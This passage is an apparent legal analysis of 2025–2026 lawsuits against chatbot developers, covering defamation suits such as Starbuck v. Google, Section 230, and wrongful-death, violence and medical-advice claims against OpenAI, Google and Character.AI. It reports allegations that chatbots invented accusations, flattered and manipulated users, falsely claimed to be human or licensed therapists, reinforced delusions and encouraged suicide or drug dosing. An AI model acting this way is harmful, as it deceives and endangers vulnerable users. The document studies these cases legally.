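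Goldman fears that the component theory could make any company that licenses a language model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. Garcia's allegations were unusually specific, because Google had once employed its customer's founders and rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, which few model suppliers have done. Goldman's concern is still reasonable, because Conway gave weight to cloud computing that many AI companies buy. Google might have shown later that someone had fixed the problems its researchers found in 2021, but a judge can't consider such evidence when deciding a motion to dismiss.

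The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction, after which the founders could raise the argument again.

#### The other claims

Florida law does not usually make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide unless the first has taken custody of the second, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the companies did not have physical custody of Sewell, but Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care because releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control. This reasoning may be more useful to future plaintiffs than the product ruling, since a negligence claim doesn't depend on a chatbot being a product.

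The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers. The companies argued that she had to show that she usually monitored his technology and read software warnings, but Conway found no authority requiring this. A consumer protection claim survived because characters insisted that they were real people and Sewell allegedly believed them, though Garcia had not alleged that he thought the characters posing as therapists held real licences.

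Conway dismissed only one claim entirely, intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida that claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be aimed at the plaintiff or happen in her presence. Garcia had not been present for her son's conversations. Conway also rejected part of a claim that Google had unfairly enriched itself. Google could not owe Garcia anything for benefiting indirectly from models trained on users' conversations, but the claim continued because Google might have received Sewell's own data.

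Some of the surviving claims were weakly supported. For one of them, Garcia relied on a Florida criminal law against simulating sexual activity online in front of a child under 16. Conway let this claim continue after noting that both sides had made only unsupported assertions about whether text messages could count as simulated sexual activity.

### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck first complained to Google in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged the company and its chief executive. He had learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. According to Adams, a Google employee contacted Starbuck the same day. The employee wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer AI tool, Gemini, that month. Starbuck wrote to the company again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal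 department received both letters.

The 22 outputs Starbuck is suing over came after the letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Four placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another said he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not argue that any of the 22 is true. Claims Journal reported that the ruling could make Google liable for Bard's statements, but Starbuck uses Bard's statements only as evidence of what Google knew.

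Google argued that defamation plaintiffs should have to meet a stricter test than Delaware's usual one, which requires only that success be conceivable. Adams found no Delaware decision that clearly imposed such a test. Volokh and Bambauer describe the state's rules as unusually permissive. A federal judge might have been more sceptical of some of Starbuck's allegations.

Google's first of three arguments was that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. Two people had allegedly approached him in 2025 because of a Google AI tool's output. One asked about an assault accusation, and the other believed that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Adams did not require their names at this stage and found their accounts sufficient when combined with the AI's supposed admission that it had misinformed 2.8 million users. At the hearing, Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that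 the two would eventually have to be named and questioned, and that this might be a problem.

Google also argued that no reasonable person would believe its AI, because the company warns users about errors. Adams declined to consider the warnings until there was evidence, since they were not in the complaint and she did not know which of them had reached which users.

Google's second argument was that Starbuck had not shown actual malice. Plaintiffs can prove this indirectly, for example by showing that a publisher invented a story or refused to correct a known error. Starbuck relied on his earlier warning letters and on a claim that Google's AI had generated a statement admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams had not seen the letters, but she thought the right people at Google might have read them and done nothing.

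She also accepted, for now, the allegation that the AI might be able to examine its own design and describe it accurately. This allegation is likely to carry little weight at trial, because a language model produces statements about its maker's motives in the same way as its other answers, and a leading question can easily produce a confession. Google suspects that this happened here. The letters are much better evidence, if they are specific enough.

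Finally, Google argued that Starbuck had to show damage under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. Adams did not need to choose between Tennessee and Delaware law, because Tennessee's highest court accepts emotional distress as an injury in defamation cases and Starbuck had described such distress. He described fears of an attack on his family, made worse by death threats and by the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk.

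Google did not raise Section 230 as a defence, and it assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling settles neither issue. Starbuck won the right to demand evidence from Google. That can be valuable in itself, because the company's internal records may show who read his letters and what it could have done about them.

#### Why Walters lost and Starbuck can continue

In both *Starbuck* and *Walters v. OpenAI*, a chatbot falsely accused a public figure of serious wrongdoing. The circumstances differed in several ways.

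| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Summary judgment, with evidence from both sides available | Motion to dismiss, before any evidence |
| Prior notice | OpenAI had no warning about the statement | Starbuck complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to Google twice in 2025 |
| Audience | One journalist, who did not believe it | Allegedly many users, including two who asked Starbuck about what they had read |
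| Warnings to users | The court knew which warnings the journalist had seen | The court had no evidence of them |
| Injury | Walters conceded that he had suffered none | Starbuck alleges emotional distress |

The difference is mostly due to the stage each case had reached. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, and lost sixteen months later.

Whether a company had notice of false output matters mainly for proving actual malice. In *Walters*, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. Google's staff, by contrast, had heard that its AI was inventing stories about Starbuck, although the 2023 complaints were about an older chatbot and different statements.

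A statement's audience affects both its meaning and the damages. Under Delaware law, the test is whether a reader would understand the statement as damaging, and the plaintiff need not prove that the reader believed it. This gives Starbuck an advantage over Walters regardless of how many people saw the statements, but he still has to show that real people received them. If the figure of 2.8 million also turns out to be invented and no one can find the two people who approached him, his case will look much more like Walters's.

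### Other rulings on false statements

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company that says it lost customers because of Google's AI, has so far won only a dispute about where to sue. It filed its case in a state court in Ramsey County, according to its *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), and Google tried to move the case to federal court. A defendant normally has 30 days to do this once it is clear that the case qualifies, which it does if the parties are from different states and a large sum is in dispute. Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that Google had acted too late, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Google had received the complaint in March 2025, with a letter putting Wolf River's losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

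The January 2026 ruling did not consider whether the defamation claim had merit, and no later decision on that point has been publicly reported. The claim could be stronger than Walters's or Starbuck's because the solar company can try to prove lost sales and can use Google's response as evidence. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Google said it "acted quickly to fix" the mistake, yet a search in November 2025 still produced the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

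Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had mixed up his biography with that of a man convicted of a terrorism offence. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use, so Battle never got a public ruling on his claim. Such terms can keep a claim out of court when the injured person is also a customer. They are less useful against a plaintiff like Wolf River Electric, whose claim is about what other people read.

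German courts have moved faster. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim injunction against xAI over a false statement its chatbot, Grok, made about public funding and the campaign group Campact. The injunction barred xAI from repeating the claim and awarded no compensation, although some reports describe it as a final finding of liability.

Two publishers won a temporary injunction against Google in Munich, in a ruling that went further than the American cases on free speech. According to Security Management, the court found that statements in an AI Overview have no free speech protection because an algorithm produces them. Conway had left that question open. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that the Munich judges also refused to limit the order to Germany, citing European rules on recognising judgments. Google plans to appeal.

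German law makes such orders easier to obtain than American law does. The publishers did not need to prove actual malice, and US courts are very reluctant to forbid speech before a full trial. An American plaintiff could also argue that a summary is the company's own statement, but would still have to meet the American tests for fault.

### Injury cases in 2026

Despite many lawsuits over deaths and injuries, no publicly reported decision between January and early December 2026 settled whether such a claim against a chatbot developer was legally sufficient, though several rulings came close enough to cause confusion.

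In the federal case *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A separate case in state court focuses on the mother's death. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss the federal case or pause it while the state case went ahead, as OpenAI had wanted. He doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, and a federal court may step aside for a state court in this way only in exceptional circumstances. His ruling concerned the overlap between the cases and did not decide whether the estate's claims have merit.

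On the same day, a state judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a suspended account locked. A woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn's order lasted until 6 May, when he would consider a longer one. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little of the company. But the order shows that a court can act within days when someone may be in danger, long before it decides who is responsible.

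The suit over the Florida State University shooting may produce a more important ruling. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss it, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one victim replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Conway's view of the duty of care under Florida law would help the widow, but it doesn't bind other judges, and the person harmed in this case was not a ChatGPT user.

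More rulings should follow from California, where one judge is managing about two dozen cases against OpenAI. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects that number could double.

### Section 230 and generated text

No court is publicly known to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answer to a user. Neither Conway nor Adams discussed the statute, so their rulings are weak evidence that the defence would fail. However, two well-funded defendants with experienced lawyers did not base their motions on it, which suggests they doubted it would succeed.

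The closest rulings concern advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) and *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision that Crowell & Moring cites, the same federal court thought that AI changes to an advertisement might fall outside Section 230. The court had not yet determined in either case what Meta's tools did.

According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, *Bouck* could matter beyond immunity. A platform that merely helps an advertiser deceive people is usually liable under federal false advertising law only if it knew about the deception. If the platform created the advertisement, a plaintiff might only have to show that its AI tool generated the text. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision does not bind other courts and that the federal appeals court may never endorse it.

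*Bouck* suggests how a court might apply Section 230 to a chatbot. An advertiser gives Meta a product and a sales message to work from, but a person who asks a chatbot about a local contractor may supply only a name, so even less of the output comes from someone other than the company. If the AI-written parts of an advertisement fall outside Section 230, an invented accusation in a chatbot's answer should too.

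Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites Volokh in response to the argument that models only remix other people's words. Volokh argues that every human writer also rearranges words learned from others, and no one thinks this excuses libel. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* favors letting courts decide one application at a time, considering the user's instructions and the developer's safeguards. It opposes a 2023 Senate proposal to exclude generative AI from Section 230 altogether.

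### Separating content from design

Plaintiffs suing social media companies developed a way around Section 230 before chatbots became popular. They began suing over the features that kept young people watching instead of over particular posts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the recent decisions as reflecting a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims rather than a general retreat from the statute.

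In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the California case that led to the social media addiction verdict of March 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not design decisions. According to Hilbert, the design choices included beauty filters, features that maximise engagement and poor age checks. A Minnesota judge took the same approach in the state's lawsuit against TikTok, finding that the state sought to impose liability only for features that facilitated known harm, not for specific content, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that a California judge tentatively reached a similar conclusion about TikTok in February.

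Courts can dismiss a claim even when plaintiffs frame it as a design defect. AI Standard of Care describes a case in which plaintiffs alleged that platforms had badly designed their systems for reporting dangerous videos. The judge dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not clearly identified a product or a defect, and because Section 230 barred the product claims, which were really about the platforms leaving other people's videos online.

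In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that when an algorithm chooses which videos to recommend, the selection is the platform's own expression, so Section 230 does not apply. The ruling helps plaintiffs overcome a Section 230 defence, but it may strengthen a First Amendment defence, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression.

The distinction between design and content is easier to apply to social media than to chatbots. On a video platform, other people make the videos, and a judge can examine the autoplay feature without deciding whether a video was harmful. A chatbot's developer produces both the app and its text. Training shapes what the model writes, so a claim that the company should have trained the model differently is also a claim that the model should have written something else.

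Goldman considers the distinction illusory even for social media. He argues that an app's design is part of the company's expression, and that no one can explain what is wrong with a feature without discussing what it conveys. He cites a court in Illinois that rejected claims over the addictive design of the game Roblox, reasoning that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful." He also argued in 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the government may not require them online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument weeks later by upholding a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, though the decision did not cover chatbots.

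Goldman's objection is weak for Garcia's allegations about age checks and limits on how long a child can use the app, because these work the same way whatever a character says. It is strongest for the remarks about suicide, which are plainly content. A character's stutter or claim to be human is harder to classify, because it is a design choice that reaches the user as words. Conway connected design to content by reasoning that the design had made the harmful conversations possible, but almost anything an app displays is possible only because of its design. If that link were always enough, her exclusion of ideas and expressions would have little effect.

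A court could keep the distinction between design and speech meaningful by looking at the remedy. The plaintiff would have to identify a change, such as an age check or an automatic break after several hours, that would probably have prevented the injury without requiring a judge to decide which ideas a chatbot may express. This test would exclude some of the worst conversations. For claims over those, the plaintiff would have to argue openly that the words themselves were wrongful, and the court would have to decide the First Amendment question that Conway postponed.

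## Pending lawsuits over deaths, injuries and violence

Most people who blame a chatbot for a death or an injury are still waiting for a court to test their evidence. The largest group is suing OpenAI in San Francisco in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431). The proceeding included 33 lawsuits on 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), though the Focal is a small local news site and the exact number may be inaccurate. No public report gives a trial date. The accounts below of what chatbots told people come mostly from complaints, and no court has found them true.

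### The San Francisco cases

Adam Raine's parents brought the first of these suits in August 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which also brought *Garcia*, filed seven more on 6 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the seven concerned six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs blamed GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They alleged that the release was too early and went ahead despite internal warnings that the model flattered and manipulated users.

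Eight days later the lawyers asked for coordination, which lets one California judge take over lawsuits that were filed in different counties but raise the same main questions. The judge can rule once on a shared legal issue, and witnesses do not have to repeat the same evidence in every case. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and may get its own trial. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

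OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. The law firm Edelson represents both plaintiffs. The Raines' suit was the oldest, so joining a larger group probably meant waiting for the newer cases to reach the same stage.

Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13, perhaps because it included a suit by Taylor Knowlton that Murphy left out because there was no proof of proper notice. His order also froze the cases until a permanent judge took over, and OpenAI could not press a challenge to any complaint in the meantime. This is partly why the complaints had gone so long without a ruling on whether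 they were legally sufficient.

Judge Ethan Schulman now manages the proceeding, in which Microsoft is also a defendant. In August he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. The proceeding has grown from about two dozen suits in July, when Swift reported that the litigation could last for years.

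*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect four suits filed on 14 October to join the San Francisco group. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that day, but in their own states' courts.

#### What the families claim

The first eight complaints all allege design defects, failure to warn and negligence. They object to ChatGPT's memory, which stores intimate details, to its humanlike displays of empathy, to its flattery, and to the way it allegedly pressed users to continue a conversation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* cautions that the lawyers' summary of these cases is partisan. The summary is also careless in places, giving one dead man's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another.

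Four of the families also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and one of the four adds manslaughter. These are still civil claims, but under a doctrine called negligence per se, a plaintiff can use the breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness. Proving that OpenAI acted deliberately will be a serious obstacle. Its staff had probably never heard of these users, so the families need either evidence that someone at the company meant to encourage suicide or a legal theory that treats the chatbot's words as the company's intention. Starbuck faces a similar difficulty in proving actual malice against Google.

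Schulman will also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, told the New York Times that the cases are hard because they are "on the line between speech and a product" (May 2026, reprinted in The Star as *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*). Schulman could adopt the distinction between design and ideas from *Garcia*, though he is not bound to. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would weaken the families' cases but not end them, because negligence law also covers services.

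Most of the early complaints concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. One of the October suits concerns a later death. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and later talked to it about Stoic philosophy. His father alleges that the chatbot introduced dark ideas about existence unprompted, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts in late March. Mathias died in April. His last conversations were presumably with a newer model, so OpenAI can't respond, as it did to another suit, that the version involved is no longer available.

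KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that, by the father's count, the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That alone proves little, since both words are ordinary in a discussion of ancient ethics, and the passages about death will matter much more.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege in their complaint that he began by asking ChatGPT ordinary questions and gradually came to treat it as a confidant. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the allegation that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place". OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, which as of May 2026 was still its only formal response to the wave of suits.

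| Issue | The parents' allegation | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | OpenAI could detect dangerous conversations, flag messages for human review and stop the exchange, but it never stopped Adam's | ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Cause | ChatGPT deepened his despair and helped him to act on it | His full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death |
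| Earlier risk | ChatGPT took on the role of a therapist | He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it |
| Remedy | The chatbot should not discuss self-harm | Such a rule would violate the First Amendment |

The parents' side of the table comes largely from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, and OpenAI's points on causation come from its *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

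The value of OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals depends on what ChatGPT did after each one. The referrals are good evidence of care if ChatGPT gave a helpline number and then refused to continue on the subject. If it carried on, they may help the parents, because they would show that the system had repeatedly detected the danger. A jury would need to read the exchanges in order. Both sides are relying on these exchanges, which are a more complete record of what the person said and heard than anyone has in most suicide cases.

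Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. But OpenAI's evidence for them is what he told ChatGPT, which also helps the plaintiffs because it shows that the company's own system had received information that he was at risk.

The parents point out that OpenAI already blocks users who ask for copyrighted material and could have used the same technology for conversations about self-harm. This is useful evidence that intervention was technically possible, but copyright blocking is a weaker model for a safer design. Refusing to reproduce song lyrics does the user almost no harm, whereas cutting off a suicidal teenager could leave him alone at the worst moment. The parents will probably need an expert to explain what ChatGPT should have done instead, such as handing the conversation to a trained person or contacting a parent.

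### Violence against other people

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court that December. The estate alleged that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Edelson PC (2026), which represents the estate, describes the case as the first wrongful death suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. This is the First County Bank case in the San Francisco group.

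Soelberg's own estate filed the federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, 18 days later. According to the complaints, Soelberg spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o over several months, and the model reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him.

Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case in April 2026, Daily Journal reports, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks a company knew about, and what OpenAI knew about self-harm may differ from what it knew about harm to others. This distinction matters for all the cases about violence. An internal test showing that a model encouraged suicidal users, for instance, would be little evidence of the danger to a user's mother. Seeborg also wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a federal court must give way.

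As a result, two courts may interpret the same conversations differently. Adams's estate has the simpler claim in one respect, because she was not the person talking to ChatGPT and OpenAI can hardly blame her for how Soelberg used it. In the federal case, a jury could assign part of the fault to Soelberg and reduce what his estate receives.

#### The shootings in Florida and British Columbia

The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-May-12-2026* (2026). She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has moved to dismiss the suit, denying that it knew of the plan or had a duty to warn, according to Law360. No public report describes a ruling on the motion.

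OpenAI will find it harder to deny knowledge in the Canadian cases. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven families of people killed or injured sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, Field (2026) reports that the families say the company chose not to report the account, rather than overlooking it. They also claim that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous.

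A flag shows that a system, and perhaps a person, detected something, but not how specific the threat was or whether the police could have acted on it. The court may also have to decide whether Californian or Canadian law governs a shooting in British Columbia.

### The stalking order

A woman known in court as Jane Doe brought the suit that led to the order of 13 April 2026 keeping a suspended ChatGPT account locked. She alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She says the chatbot also encouraged him to send her death threats.

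According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons". A safety employee reviewed and restored it the next day, although the chat logs allegedly contained the names of people he was targeting. Doe says she later sent the company a notice of abuse, without result. Police arrested the man in January and prosecutors charged him with four felonies. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and a procedural failure led to his release from a mental health facility.

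OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day. Doe sued on 9 April. OpenAI's version is hard to reconcile with Doe's, and the company's records of her notice should show which is right.

Judge Harold Kahn also told OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, Bloomberg Law reported. This was a larger burden than keeping the account locked. It gave Doe, who might be in danger, a chance to learn what her alleged stalker was planning, but it also gave her side his private conversations within four days, before anything had been proved at trial. No public report describes what happened after 6 May, when Kahn was to consider a longer order.

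Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which is unusual in a chatbot case. This claim holds someone liable for supplying something dangerous to a person they know is unfit to use it, the classic example being lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. It fits Doe's allegations well because she alleges that OpenAI took the tool away and then gave it back. The claim would be much weaker if nobody at the company had ever reviewed the user.

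### Gavalas v. Google

Most of the injury suits are against OpenAI, but Google faces one over its chatbot, Gemini. Joel Gavalas sued in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, who died by suicide in Florida in October 2025, aged 36. Edelson PC, which represents him, calls it the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. No decision on the merits has been publicly reported.

Google was also a defendant in *Garcia*, where it could argue that another company had built the app, but it cannot use that defence for Gemini. Gavalas's case will also test how much the arguments against ChatGPT depend on GPT-4o. Evidence about OpenAI's launch decisions is of little use against Google, so Gavalas has to show what Google knew about its own model.

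### Medical advice

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. He had been asking ChatGPT how to use drugs safely. At first it refused and suggested seeing a professional, but over time it began to recommend doses. On his last night, it warned him that a combination might be unsafe but still suggested an amount. His parents sued in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach" and an unlicensed medical adviser, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026).

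Nelson's parents want damages and a pause of ChatGPT Health, a newer service that lets users upload their medical records. OpenAI replied in the press that the version Nelson used no longer exists, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that its safeguards have improved. Later improvements are largely irrelevant to the damages claim, which depends on how the product behaved in 2025, but they are more relevant to the request for a pause. Nelson never used ChatGPT Health, so his parents must show that it shares the older model's faults.

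In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death earlier in the year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They also allege that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The Florida pastor who sued in July over a delayed diagnosis makes the simpler claim that the advice was wrong.

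Licensing laws are mainly for the state to enforce, but a family can try to use a breach as evidence of negligence or of an unlawful business practice. OpenAI can reply that a chatbot giving health information resembles a medical handbook, which needs no licence. That argument is reasonable when the chatbot answers a general question about side effects. It is much less convincing when the chatbot gives a particular patient a schedule for reducing a prescribed drug, which is the kind of decision a doctor makes. OpenAI could also dispute whether the schedule caused the death, because epilepsy sometimes kills people who take their medication as prescribed.

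### The arguments over causation

#### Did the chatbot change the user's state of mind?

The families must first show that the chatbot made the user's condition worse. Goldman, who criticized *Garcia* on free speech grounds, also doubts that they can prove this. He told the New York Times that most of the suits claim complex psychological effects, and that "trying to reverse-engineer a single cause is just not possible in most cases".

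But negligence law doesn't require a single cause. Under California's substantial-factor test, a defendant that makes an existing illness worse can be liable for the added harm. Hagens Berman, the firm acting for Soelberg's estate, seems to rely on this test when it describes "a delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe". The firm concedes that he was vulnerable and blames ChatGPT for building on that vulnerability. Causation is easier for the Habib family to argue, because Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems.

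Goldman's objection still matters in practice. In drug and chemical cases, courts usually require proof that the product can cause the injury and that it did so in the particular plaintiff. The lawyers who sought coordination stated flatly that chatbots can cause psychosis, citing early research. But hours of conversation with a chatbot may also be a symptom of developing delusions. Dated chat logs can help distinguish the two explanations if friends, teachers or doctors noticed when the person began to change.

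#### Did the user's own decision break the chain?

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which an earlier careless party is not responsible. They treat many crimes the same way. OpenAI can therefore argue that its chatbot, even if badly designed, did not legally cause the deaths.

The families' best answer is that a suicide does not break the chain of causation if the risk of suicide is what made the company's conduct careless. A psychiatric hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unsupervised cannot escape liability by arguing that the patient chose to die. Likewise, if the fault in GPT-4o was that it encouraged people in despair, suicide was the foreseeable result. The analogy is imperfect because a hospital has accepted a particular patient into its care and knows the diagnosis, while OpenAI offers the same chatbot to everyone. It is closer when the user has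 repeatedly told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

Lawsuits over violence are harder for plaintiffs than those over suicide, because a user who talks about suicide has revealed the danger, and many killers never do. The medical cases are the easiest, because Nelson and the woman with epilepsy allegedly followed the advice they received and did not intend to harm themselves. OpenAI would more naturally argue that they ignored warnings, but in California that argument reduces damages instead of defeating the claim.

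#### Would a safer chatbot have prevented the harm?

In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI says ChatGPT supplied facts available from public sources. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, removing them from ChatGPT would have changed nothing. This is a strong defence to a claim based only on the information ChatGPT gave him.

The comparison with a search engine does not rebut the allegation that a chatbot validated a delusion or encouraged someone over several months, because a search engine does neither. For those claims, the plaintiffs need to identify a particular change and show that it would probably have prevented the harm. Ending a conversation may send a determined user to another chatbot. A warning to a parent or a doctor might have more effect, and Adam Raine's age makes that argument stronger in his case than in a 48-year-old's.

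### The arguments over duty

A company can cause harm without being liable if it had no legal duty to prevent that harm. Whether it had a duty depends largely on how a court describes what the company did. People generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk, but they need not rescue a stranger from a danger they did not create. The families say OpenAI created the risk by releasing a model that flatters and encourages its users. In the shooting cases, OpenAI is closer to a bystander, because it is accused of failing to warn anyone.

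The families can answer that OpenAI was not a bystander, because its product took part in the conversation. This argument is strongest where ChatGPT allegedly reinforced the violent idea, as in the Soelberg cases, and weaker where a user already had a complete plan and asked a few factual questions.

In *Tarasoff* (1976), a well-known exception to the rule about strangers, California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Plaintiffs who describe ChatGPT as a therapist will want to draw the comparison. OpenAI can reply that *Tarasoff* depends on a professional relationship with one patient and a trained judgment about the danger, neither of which a developer has just because its chatbot sounds human.

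What OpenAI knew may therefore matter more than any label. In the Florida case, OpenAI denies knowing about the gunman's plan. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it had allegedly flagged the account. In the stalking case, an employee had allegedly reviewed the account and restored it, and the victim herself had complained. If these allegations are true, a court could find a duty in the stalking case without deciding that OpenAI must monitor all its users for signs of violence.

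Such a general duty would be hard to carry out. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to OpenAI figures cited by the plaintiffs' lawyers. If a detector wrongly reported one user in 100,000, the police would receive 7,000 mistaken reports each week, many of them about novelists, worried relatives or people making dark jokes. Some users in distress would also stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few who might have no one else to tell.

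These drawbacks are a good reason not to require a report for every automated flag. They are a weaker reason not to report once an employee has read the messages and found a credible threat against an identifiable person, because few accounts will reach that point. OpenAI could still argue that its reviewer made a reasonable judgment based on the available information. A jury would then have to consider what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, and whether the company had given its staff clear instructions on when to call the police.

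## Settlements and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

The first families to sue over chatbot deaths agreed to settle before trial. On 7 January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's case over her son's suicide, less than eight months after Judge Conway had let most of it proceed. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, they also agreed to settle cases that other parents had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, so anyone with an unpaid claim against it must now compete with its other creditors.

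### The January 2026 settlements

In court filings, the companies reported a "settlement in principle", meaning that the two sides had agreed on the outline but had not completed the final terms. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) lists the families' claims as negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. In one case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

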